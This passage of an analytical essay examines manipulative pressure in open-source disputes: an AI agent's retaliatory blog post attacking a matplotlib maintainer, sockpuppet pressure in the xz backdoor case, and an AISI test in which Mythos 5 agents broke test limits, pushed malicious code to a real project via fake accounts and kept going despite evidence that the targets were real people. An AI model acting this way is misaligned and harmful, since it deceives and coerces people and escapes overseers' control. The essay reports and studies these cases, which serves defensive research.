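About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced in Shambaugh's fourth post, they described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs and to blog often, and when it reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually told it to respond without checking with the operator first. The operator said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it went up, and that their only response to the complaints was "you should act more professional". They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. Although the file included the line "Don't be an asshole", it also described the agent as a "scientific programming God"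 and instructed it not to stand down when it was right.

Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He supports the first explanation by noting that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. But an agent can run continuously and still take an instruction partway through. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that an operator could also easily make one do it. Gizmodo was more sceptical and pointed to an earlier post on the agent's blog that looked like a template, with blanks for key insights and interesting findings. This suggests that somebody had set the agent up to turn small events into personal stories, which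 could explain some of the tone even if nobody ordered an attack on Shambaugh.

Willison called the episode a public attack on someone's reputation to coerce them into approving code. It is an unusual sort of coercion, because Shambaugh had refused before he learned of any penalty. The agent never wrote "merge this or I will write about you", and it didn't offer to take the post down in exchange for a merge. The post was retaliation for the first refusal. But maintainers can reopen a request, and the agent was plainly pressing for that in its comment in the thread. The post could also frighten other maintainers who considered closing the agent's requests, because they would know the penalty in advance. If a person had planned that effect, the post would be a threat to everyone else the agent dealt with.

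### What the blog post claimed

Much of the post consisted of claims that people could check or debate. It said that the maintainers had closed the request for reasons other than bad code, which was true at the time. It also said that projects should judge code on its merits, whether a human or an AI wrote it, which is a reasonable position that many people hold. A post that said only this, and explained why the rule about humans was a mistake, would have been legitimate advocacy.

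Other statements were false. The post said Shambaugh had decided that AI agents weren't welcome, as if this were his private prejudice, but he was applying a project rule, and the post ignored the reasons for it. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as facts. It drew on a search of his contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, which could in principle have been fair criticism of a pattern, but such criticism depends on accurate details.

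The rest was speculation about motive. The post said that the agent's work had threatened Shambaugh, that he feared losing his value as a programmer, and that he was defending a "little fiefdom". It called this "insecurity, plain and simple" but offered no evidence of what he felt. He had found an improvement, worked out the solution and left it for a stranger to take the credit, which someone guarding a fiefdom doesn't usually do.

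These parts of the post probably did the most to attract readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog and not to his account or the full thread. He published no count, and he was not a neutral observer. Some of those commenters may have agreed with the agent about policy without believing what it said about him. Still, a reader who saw only the agent's post could not have known that the task was meant for beginners.

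Shambaugh limited the damage because he recognised at once that he was dealing with an AI agent and had several hours free that day to write a reply. Many volunteers would have spent the evening worrying that an angry stranger might come to their house.

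## False identities and manufactured agreement

MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh under a single name, so anyone reading the matplotlib thread could see the complaint had one source. If five accounts had made the same complaint, Shambaugh might reasonably have wondered whether he was being unfair. People are right to take agreement seriously, and a contributor can exploit this with sockpuppets, extra accounts that one party runs and presents as independent people.

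### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose the maintainer of Ana's date library thinks her bug has a one in five chance of affecting many users. A stranger then reports the same bug, and such a report is three times as likely if the bug is widespread as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the maintainer should multiply the odds by three, from 1:4 to 3:4, a chance of about 43%. Five independent reports would multiply the original odds by 243 (three to the fifth power), to 243:4, a chance of more than 98%.

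If one person wrote all five reports, the maintainer should stay at 43%, because the other four only repeat the first. If that person would have posted them whether or not the bug was widespread, the reports are not evidence that it is, and the chance is still 20%.

People who know each other can still be independent witnesses, as long as each might have said something different if the facts had been different. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), discusses followers who would believe whatever their guru said. However many of them there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. But two of Ana's colleagues who each ran the code and got the wrong date are useful witnesses, even if she asked them to try it.

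Some claims can be checked without relying on anyone's word. If Ana posts a test that fails on 29 February, the maintainer can run it, and it doesn't matter who wrote it. Sockpuppets do more damage in disputes that no test can settle, such as those over how many users want a feature, whether a maintainer is too slow, or whether a newcomer deserves more authority.

### Real, recruited and invented supporters

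Ana's supporters could be strangers who found the thread because they had the same bug, colleagues she asked to comment, or Ana herself using other accounts. Wikipedia's editors have had to write rules for all three cases, because they settle many disputes through open discussion, which a crowd of newcomers can easily distort.

Wikipedia calls it canvassing when someone notifies people about a discussion in order to sway the result. Its guideline allows notices that are public, neutrally worded, and sent to a limited number of people who weren't chosen for their opinions. Under that guideline, Ana could post "There's a discussion about leap-year dates here, comments welcome" on the library's user forum, but she couldn't write privately to six friends who already disliked the maintainer.

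Recruited supporters are real people and may believe what they write, but they make a view look more common than it is, because nobody sees the people Ana didn't ask. She can largely fix this by saying "I asked my team to comment", which lets the maintainer allow for it. Canvassing also matters less in most software projects than on Wikipedia, since maintainers don't have to follow the majority, and some ask users to vote for the features they want.

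Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy is stricter. Editors may have a second account for some purposes, such as protecting their privacy, but they can't use two accounts to create an illusion of support. The policy also covers people who join the site just to back a friend. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on the site's most difficult disputes, has decided that editors who can't tell whether they are dealing with one person or several people who behave alike may treat them as one. This saves editors a lot of investigation, but it means a newcomer who sincerely agrees with someone can be treated as that person's second account.

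### The pressure on xz's maintainer

In 2022 Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan had been sending him patches since late 2021. The programmer Russ Cox collected the mailing-list messages in "Timeline of the xz open source attack" (2024).

In April, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still pending and wrote, "Patches spend years on this mailing list." In May, an account named Dennis Ens said it had waited a week for an answer to an earlier question and asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan had been helping him and might have a bigger role in future.

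Kumar then wrote that there would be no progress until xz had a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest or didn't care. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. A week later Kumar told him, "Right now you choke your repo." Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

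Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish new versions of xz, and two released in early 2024 contained a backdoor. Other little-known accounts urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March while investigating why logins on a test machine had slowed slightly. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions.

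Nobody has publicly proved who Jia Tan was, or that the same party ran the Kumar and Ens accounts. People suspect a connection because those accounts had almost no history elsewhere and stopped posting once Jia Tan had authority. It is also unclear how much the messages influenced Collin. He had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst of them arrived, and an exhausted volunteer might well have welcomed a capable helper anyway.

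Most of these messages would pass as ordinary user frustration. Patches were waiting, as Collin admitted, and Ens's first question was a reminder of the kind many projects invite. Even the suggestion that a tired maintainer should share the work is common advice, and often kind. Kumar's later messages were unpleasant, and pressing harder after Collin had mentioned his health was cruel, but real users do this too. Collin couldn't have worked out from the emails whether Kumar and Ens were two rude, impatient strangers who depended on xz, or were working with Jia Tan and deceiving him about who wanted a new maintainer and why.

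### F-Droid and the warning signs

After the discovery, Hans-Christoph Steiner described a similar episode from a few years earlier at F-Droid, the catalogue of open-source Android apps where he is a developer. A newcomer had submitted a better search feature, and several unfamiliar accounts pressed the maintainers to merge it. The maintainers found a security flaw in the code and did not merge it. Steiner saw the same tactics as in the xz case, but the evidence of deception is weaker because users had frequently requested the feature, and honest programmers often make the same kind of mistake.

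In April 2024, two organisations that support open-source projects, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, published a joint warning. OpenJS had received a series of similar emails under different names, urging it to update a popular JavaScript project to fix critical vulnerabilities that the senders did not specify. The senders wanted to become maintainers, though they had done little for the project. The foundations listed warning signs for maintainers, but all the social signs could also have innocent explanations.

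| Warning sign | How an honest contributor could show it |
|---|---|
| Friendly but persistent messages from someone little known | Every newcomer is little known, and some projects tell contributors to send weekly reminders |
| A newcomer asks to become a maintainer | A company that depends on a neglected project offers someone to look after it |
| Other unknown accounts support the request | Users often open an account just to say they have the same problem |
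| Urgency that would cut a review short | The reporter has found a serious flaw and is frightened |
| Messages that make the maintainer feel inadequate | The project is slow and someone says so bluntly |

A maintainer who treated every sign as proof of an attack would drive away the people most likely to help. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if the newcomer wants authority over the project and won't give details. "Which vulnerability do you mean?" is a good reply because an honest person can usually answer it in a sentence or ask to answer privately. But the question wouldn't have exposed Jia Tan, who sent working patches for two years.

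### An AI agent that endorsed its own code

In July 2026, an AI agent made a harmful contribution and invented supporters within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into practice networks it had built. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, nine included such actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

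In the worst run, the Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. According to The Record, the agent endorsed the code from fake accounts and emailed the developers under invented names to persuade them to approve it. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

The agent also objected to being accused. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." But The Record reports that a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, so the agent may have been answering that user instead of the maintainer. An honest contributor whose code had set off a false alarm could have made the same appeal to fairness, but the agent's appeal was dishonest because the warning was accurate.

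The test conditions were unusual, so nine runs out of 43 is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But these conditions don't fully explain the behavior, since in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

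### The October replays

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces its investigation into how far the model's failure to respect limits had contributed to the incident. Both groups had models continue from points in the record of the worst run.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83% to 13% when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to say that the attack could harm real people. A later warning had much less effect. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in only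 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

During the original run, the agent had described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it is less clear that it was trying to deceive anybody, though the maintainer received false endorsements either way. Working for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary that served as the agent's memory, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO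 NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments they found all supported carrying on. In about half its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited the fact that the project or its owner's profile invited feedback or contributions, treating this ordinary courtesy as a sign that the person was fake.

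The same researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an unrelated project. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of the later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in 0%. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning invented results, so it might behave differently on the real internet. False identities were sometimes more common than attempts to deliver malicious code. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of trials and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%.

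Anthropic's newer models clearly did better, but it is uncertain why. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its newer models are less likely to act destructively. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of being tested; AISI says it can't tell. Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of the simulated trials, while the newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently with a real maintainer.

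AISI's caution seems right on this evidence. The newer models may well have improved, but low rates in simulations can't show this if the models recognise the simulations. Replaying the real incident doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Järviniemi and colleagues thought Opus 5.5's restraint in their replays might be partly due to suspecting a test.

### Honest pseudonyms

Deception about identity is the clearest mark of manipulation in a contribution dispute, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to praise your own patch while pretending to be someone else. But the deception often can't be detected from a single message. A comment like "I tested this and it works for me. Could someone merge it?" is helpful when it comes from a stranger, but fraudulent when the patch's author posts it under another name.

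Readers can only find this kind of deception by comparing accounts and their histories, and the comparison often proves nothing. Two colleagues may join on the same day, share a writing style and support each other because they have run into the same bug, while a careful deceiver may create accounts that don't resemble each other. A maintainer with doubts can treat ten similar comments as one argument and check whether it is any good, without deciding whether the accounts are genuine.

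Many honest contributors also hide who they are. They may have an employer who dislikes outside work, have been stalked, or prefer to keep their hobbies separate from their name. Some have reason to expect unfair treatment. Terrell and colleagues (2017), in "Gender differences and bias in open source", found that women who were new to a project had their pull requests accepted less often when their profiles revealed their gender. The data came from existing records rather than an experiment, so they can't prove bias was the cause, but a newcomer who had read the study could sensibly choose a gender-neutral name.

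Unlike a sockpuppet, a pseudonym hides someone's name without falsely suggesting that another person agrees. The Linux kernel's rules now reflect roughly this distinction. Contributors used to have to sign their work with a real name, but since 2023 they have been able to use any "known identity", including a nickname, as long as it isn't anonymous. A stable nickname lets other developers look up someone's past work and hold them to what they said before.

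A pseudonym can still mislead if it hides something the maintainer is relying on. Someone who recommends replacing a library with one their employer sells ought to disclose that, whatever name they use. A long record under one name is reassuring but doesn't prove honesty, as the Jia Tan case showed. Whether an AI agent should also have to disclose that it is an AI depends on further arguments about scale and responsibility.

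Ana could have sent all her messages as "leapday29" without deceiving anyone, but she would have deceived people if she had opened a second account to agree with herself.

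## Why annotators disagree about manipulative pressure

People often disagree about whether a message is manipulative, even when they know who sent it. This is a problem for developers of tools that detect manipulative pressure, because they train and test these tools on messages already labelled by people, known as annotators.

Suppose two annotators see this message from Ana without the rest of the thread: "This is the third time I've asked. The library still corrupts dates, and you still won't say why you closed my fix." One labels it manipulative because it seems designed to make a volunteer feel guilty, while the other calls it a fair complaint. Their disagreement has four likely explanations.

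- The definition is unclear. Their instructions say that exploiting guilt is manipulative, but not whether this includes a true complaint that happens to cause guilt.
- They lack context. Neither knows what the maintainer has already told Ana, so each imagines a different history.
- They have different values or experience. One used to maintain a library and got messages like this at midnight, while the other once had a patch ignored for a year.
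- One of them made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button.

Better instructions would reduce disagreement caused by an unclear definition, the full thread would supply missing context, and a second review would catch many of the mistakes. But training can't remove the difference in experience between an annotator who used to be a maintainer and one who was ignored as a contributor, and it isn't obvious that they should give the same answer.

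### The same message in different threads

Suppose the thread shows that Ana has asked twice why the later patch was a better fit, and nobody has replied. Then everything in her message is true, and her request is fair.

In another version of the thread, the maintainer explained the day before that Ana's patch rewrites the whole date parser and is too much to maintain. "You still won't say why" is then false, and Ana seems to be blaming a volunteer for not giving a reason they had already given. But an annotator who reads further might find that she posted an hour later, "Sorry, I've only just seen your reply," which makes her false statement an honest mistake. Annotators could reasonably label the same words in three different ways, depending on how much of the thread they read.

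Researchers have mostly measured how context affects judgments of toxicity rather than manipulation. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), two groups of annotators judged the same 250 Wikipedia comments, but only one group saw the discussion title and the comment each was replying to. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), one pool of annotators labelled tweets alone, then labelled them again three months later with up to five earlier tweets shown. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when annotators saw the context.

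Context didn't cause all of these changes. Sometimes the annotators judged wrongly in one of the two rounds, and some tweets were so unclear that the choice was arbitrary either way. Most online comments are plainly harmless with or without context, which keeps the overall percentages low. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which compares labels for 10,000 posts, annotators unanimously labelled the vast majority non-toxic both with and without context. Context probably matters more for manipulative pressure, which often can't be judged from the wording alone, but these studies didn't test that.

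Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, but the models don't necessarily use context as people do. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), human raters labeled replies to toxic posts as toxic 2.48 times as often as replies to civil posts when they couldn't see the earlier post, and 3.36 times as often when they could. For the models, the ratio fell when the earlier post was visible, from 1.46 to 1.24 for Haiku and from 1.70 to 0.98 for Qwen. The models seem to have judged toxic replies more leniently when they appeared next to another toxic post. A model given Ana's whole thread might therefore still read it differently from a person.

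### Different views and plain mistakes

Even annotators who have read the same thread may see it differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) puts this as a formula:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the common reading of message j, δᵢⱼ is the amount by which annotator i departs from it, and μᵢⱼ is what that annotator thinks. The label the annotator records can differ from μᵢⱼ because of error. Suppose the common reading of Ana's message is 4 out of 10 for pressure, and the former maintainer's experience adds 2. The former maintainer thinks the message deserves a 6 but accidentally clicks 9, and the researcher sees only the 9.

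One way to tell a slip from an opinion is to ask the annotator again later. If the former maintainer answers 6 next time, the 9 was probably a mistake. Another is to ask for the annotator's reasons. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much disagreement about the relations between sentences came from error, in which other people identified the cues behind each label. A similar method could work here. If an annotator calls Ana's message a threat and highlights "third time", somebody can ask what the annotator thought she was threatening to do.

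Research on other tasks suggests that much disagreement between annotators isn't error. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that annotators of one dataset differed in how often they chose each label and in whom they tended to agree with, which wouldn't happen if ambiguous examples were the only cause of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two collections in which people chose between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Which answer someone prefers is more a matter of taste than whether somebody lied, so error could explain a larger share of the disagreement about manipulation.

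### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will sometimes agree by chance, especially if both give nearly everything the same label. Cohen's kappa measures agreement and corrects for chance. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 threads.

| | B: manipulative | B: not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: manipulative** | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| **A: not manipulative** | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

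They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 threads, so their raw agreement is 0.80. To work out chance agreement, imagine that each had handed out the same number of labels at random. Both would say "manipulative" with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, and both would say "not manipulative" with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. Added together, these give a chance agreement of 0.675. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

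κ = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.125 / 0.325 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.60 is substantial and above 0.80 almost perfect. By that standard, A and B agree rather poorly. The raw figure of 80% looks better because most of it comes from threads that neither flagged. Of the 30 threads that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 10.

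Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If A and B had agreed that 40 threads were manipulative and 40 were not, and each had flagged ten that the other didn't, their raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Kappas from datasets with very different shares of manipulation are therefore risky to compare.

Annotators can have a high kappa and still apply the wrong labels. For example, two annotators who flag every message containing "disappointed", and no others, will agree perfectly. We also can't tell from a low kappa whether annotators disagreed because of bad instructions, different values or fatigue.

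### How researchers labelled manipulation

For MentalManip, a 2024 collection of film dialogues, Wang and colleagues hired 17 college students and had three of them label each dialogue. Agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, so at least one disagreed on more than a quarter. The researchers had expected only moderate agreement because they consider judgements of manipulation very subjective.

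Their definition may have contributed to the disagreement. It covers using language to influence or control someone's "psychological state or perception" for the manipulator's benefit. Taken literally, it includes Ana posting a test that proves her bug is real, since the test changes the maintainer's perception and she benefits. The students presumably excluded honest persuasion but had to decide for themselves what qualified.

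Several groups then looked for more natural conversations. *SELF-PERCEPT* introduces MultiManip, which uses group conversations from reality shows on the grounds that films follow familiar tropes. Reality shows are also edited for drama, so this is only a partial improvement. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) presents ReaMent, which contains 5,000 dialogues from web videos. *CLAIM* (2025) describes LegalCon, which contains 1,063 courtroom dialogues that its four creators labelled themselves, with some help from language models. They checked agreement on 100 dialogues afterwards and tried to keep only those on which a majority agreed.

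ReaMent also leaves out labels considered low quality and includes a stricter subset of dialogues on which every annotator agreed. Filtering removes mistakes, but it also removes the hardest cases, so a detector may do well on the filtered set and badly on the threads people argue about. Unanimity also doesn't prove that a case is easy. If half of all readers would call a message manipulative, three annotators chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time.

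A more recent dataset, *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), preserves the disagreement between annotators. It contains 1,021 texts in which somebody tries to influence a young person. A language model wrote the texts, and people edited them to sound realistic. A teenager (aged 18 or 19), a parent, a teacher, a psychologist and a communication expert then annotated each text. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, and for the rating scales they used a version that penalises large differences more than small ones.

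| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Did the target give in? | 0.914 |
| How strongly did the target resist? | 0.680 |
| How clearly is influence present? | 0.414 |
| How openly did the influencer show their intention? | 0.303 |
| How serious could the consequences be? | 0.143 |

The annotators agreed most about what the target did and much less about the influencer's intention or what might happen next. The highest agreement figure is inflated, though, because the calculation leaves out "hard to assess" answers, which annotators gave 2,032 times when asked whether the target gave in.

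In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously in ripped jeans. A teenage annotator thought giving in could have significant consequences, such as low self-esteem. A communication expert rated the consequences as moderate, and added that Kuba was using a technique of his own when he said that everyone wears jeans like that. Both comments are reasonable, but they come from only two people, and the published kappas pool all five groups, so we can't tell from them whether teenagers and experts differ in general.

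Agreement can be much higher when a task gives people evidence to check. InfoCon, the dataset in *What People Choose Not to Say*, covers manipulation of information in conversations. A GPT-based system produced the labels, and the dataset's creators kept those that passed checks against the source evidence. When people relabelled 100 of the examples without seeing the original labels, kappa was 0.819. That is encouraging, but the checks may have removed the examples that people would have disagreed about.

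Training helps too, at least on related tasks. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) describes two annotators who labelled psychological defences, such as denial, in supportive conversations. They met after each practice round to discuss disagreements and revise their guide. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.426 in the second round to 0.667 in the fourth, and was 0.639 on the full dataset. Clearer definitions probably account for some of the improvement, but the annotators may also have learned each other's habits.

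### The missing dataset

There doesn't appear to be a public dataset of open-source threads labelled for polite pressure. The closest is a set of 404 GitHub threads that maintainers had locked as "too heated", "spam" or "off-topic", with 5,961 comments labelled for kinds of incivility. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* used GPT-4o to pick out the toxic comments, and two people who then labelled comments for toxicity reached a kappa of 0.78. *Toxicity Ahead* draws on the same threads. This collection probably contains few cases of polite pressure, because a contributor who wears a maintainer down with kind reminders may never get a thread locked.

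The emails that pressured xz's maintainer would be an obvious addition, but they would be hard to label fairly because anyone who knows about the backdoor will read Jigar Kumar's complaints as part of a plot. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an analysis of the attack, concedes that Jia Tan's behaviour is hard to tell from an enthusiastic legitimate contributor's. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), nobody had yet tried to detect such behaviour automatically in other projects.

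### Pushback at Google

Annotators usually took no part in the conversations they label, so they don't know firsthand how those conversations felt. In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked the participants themselves about pushback at Google, where reviewers must approve nearly all code. They defined pushback as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. This is mostly pressure by reviewers on authors, the opposite direction from Ana's messages.

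After interviewing 14 developers, the researchers tried to predict pushback from review records, without looking at the wording. They flagged a review if the reviewer spent more than 48 minutes on it, if the author spent more than 112 minutes getting it through, or if the two sides sent at least nine batches of comments. Each cutoff marked roughly the longest tenth of reviews. They then surveyed developers, including 606 authors, who said whether a particular review had caused any of five feelings, such as frustration or a sense of conflict.

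Among authors whose reviews had all three flags, 49% reported at least one of the five feelings, compared with 7% of those whose reviews had none. The flags caught 98% of the reviews that frustrated the author, but only 11% of flagged reviews had frustrated the author. Each of the other four feelings occurred in between 6% and 10% of flagged reviews. The survey deliberately included many flagged reviews, and Egelman and colleagues expect the flags to miss more cases among all of Google's reviews.

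A long review can simply be helpful. One author whose review was flagged said he had enjoyed learning from the reviewer. Reviews that took both sides a long time but needed few rounds weren't significantly more likely to cause bad feelings than unflagged ones. Authors seem to have minded repeated rounds more than the total work, which is consistent with the idea that a maintainer might find five short reminders worse than one long message.

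Developers who hadn't taken part in a review also rated how the code's author might have felt. Like the authors, they reported more frustration when a review had many rounds and took the reviewer a long time. Egelman and colleagues conclude that outsiders generally detect pushback as authors do. That is a little strong, since two groups can respond to the same signs without picking out the same reviews. The outsiders also worked at Google, so they knew what a normal review there looks like.

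Code authors knew their own feelings but often had to guess at the reviewer's motives. One thought a reviewer wanted the change to help with a promotion. Another feared that an old argument had carried over into the review, but added, "I don't know." A maintainer who feels pressured by Ana is in the same position. The feeling is real and worth recording, but a fair complaint can cause it too. Egelman and colleagues warn against using their flags to report people to managers or to replace human judgement. They suggest that a bot could instead point out when a review has become unusually long and propose talking elsewhere.

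### One label or many

When several annotators label a message, researchers usually take a majority vote and discard the individual answers. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues against this. She accepts that a single answer makes sense for questions such as whether "learn" is a verb. But when people judge whether a comment is toxic, more than one answer may be reasonable, and a majority vote keeps only one. She calls this reasonable disagreement human label variation and distinguishes it from errors such as lapses of attention.

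The case for voting is mostly practical. A detector has to flag a message or leave it alone, a vote cancels out isolated mistakes, and a single correct answer makes detectors easy to compare. Keeping every label also means keeping the mistakes, and Plank acknowledges that telling mistakes from reasonable differences is an unsolved problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) takes a sensible middle position by not assuming in advance that variation is either useful information or noise.

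Voting hides how much annotators disagreed, because a 3–2 split and a 5–0 verdict get the same label. It also makes some labels depend on who happened to be working. If 30% of readers would call a message manipulative, a random panel of five will label it manipulative by majority vote about 16% of the time. If most of the panel are maintainers, the vote will mainly record what maintainers think.

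Keeping the spread of judgements costs more. A team that can afford 3,000 labels can have 3,000 messages labelled once or 300 messages labelled ten times, and even ten answers give only a rough idea of what readers in general would say. Developers also need training methods and scores that can handle divided opinion. Plank found that most papers proposing such methods still tested them against single labels. Xu and colleagues, who want researchers to publish each annotator's answers, admit that this takes more computing and more money.

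Xu and colleagues go further than Plank's original argument and treat variation as an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of people's values. They are writing mainly about data used to teach AI models which answers people prefer, and their argument is less persuasive when the question is whether Ana lied about a bug. For cases that need a single decision, they sensibly suggest copying courts that issue one ruling and publish the dissents. A project could hide Ana's message but record that two of five reviewers thought she hadn't seen the maintainer's reply, so she would know what to say in an appeal.

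Much of this disagreement is easier to resolve if annotators answer narrower questions. They can look up whether the maintainer had already given a reason, but there may be no right answer to whether the message put unfair pressure on a volunteer. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) propose splitting a difficult category into yes-or-no questions and testing them before settling on final labels. They tried this on sentences in commercial documents that might help justify a purchase. The disagreement was concentrated in a few questions, and nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. Messages in contribution disputes may well fit more than one category too, because a contributor can make a sound argument and exploit guilt in the same sentence.

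### A labelling scheme

A scheme for contribution disputes could record four things separately. The table shows how an annotator might fill it in for Ana's message, in the version where the maintainer had replied the day before.

| Field | What the annotator records | Ana's message |
|---|---|---|
| Observable acts | Yes-or-no answers: does the message repeat a request, add information, ignore an answer, make a false claim, or attach a penalty to refusal? | Repeats a request; ignores an answer; falsely says that the maintainer gave no reason |
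| Context seen | The message alone, the thread so far, later messages, or the contributor's posts elsewhere | The thread so far |
| Inferred intent | A best guess, the words that support it and another possible explanation, or "can't tell" | Can't tell; she may have missed the reply |
| Confidence | A rating from 1 to 5 for each answer above | 5 for the false claim, 1 for intent |

The acts largely follow the five questions about truth, reasons, penalties, earlier answers and burden. Annotators would first label the message alone and save their answers, then read the thread and label the message again. Comparing the two sets of labels would help estimate how much context matters. Some weeks later, the annotators would relabel a sample, as the IMPACTeen annotators did with 30 texts each, to show how often they contradict themselves.

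If two annotators have seen the same context and recorded the same acts, but only one calls the message manipulative, they probably have different definitions or different values. Each can then explain the rule they applied. If they understood the instructions differently, the researchers can rewrite the instructions. If the annotators still disagree after that, they probably have different values, and the researchers should keep both answers.

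The scheme would take 500 hours if five annotators each spent 12 minutes on each of 500 messages, not counting repeats or meetings. Annotators would also need expertise to identify some of the "observable" acts, because someone who can't read the code may not know whether a new test adds anything. Annotators who share a prejudice could fill in every field confidently and agree with each other, so a separate analysis would have to check whether they make more mistakes about some groups of contributors than others.

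Nor would the scheme uncover facts that aren't in the thread, such as whether the accounts that pressed xz's maintainer belonged to real users.

Publishing the labels also creates a privacy problem, because anyone can find the author of a public comment by searching for its text. If a dataset lists a stranger's guess about Ana's motives, people on her next project could come across it. Researchers could publish the acts and the context, and release the guesses about intent only to people who agree not to identify anyone.

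## Who is harmed when legitimate complaints are flagged

A detector trained on carefully labelled threads will still make mistakes. If manipulative pressure is rare, most of the threads it flags may be legitimate, even when its error rates seem low.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 of 10,000 threads, or 1%, contain manipulative pressure. A detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 threads. Of the 585 threads it flags, only 90, about 15%, are manipulative. A project that punished people based on a flag alone would wrong five or six honest contributors for each manipulator it caught.

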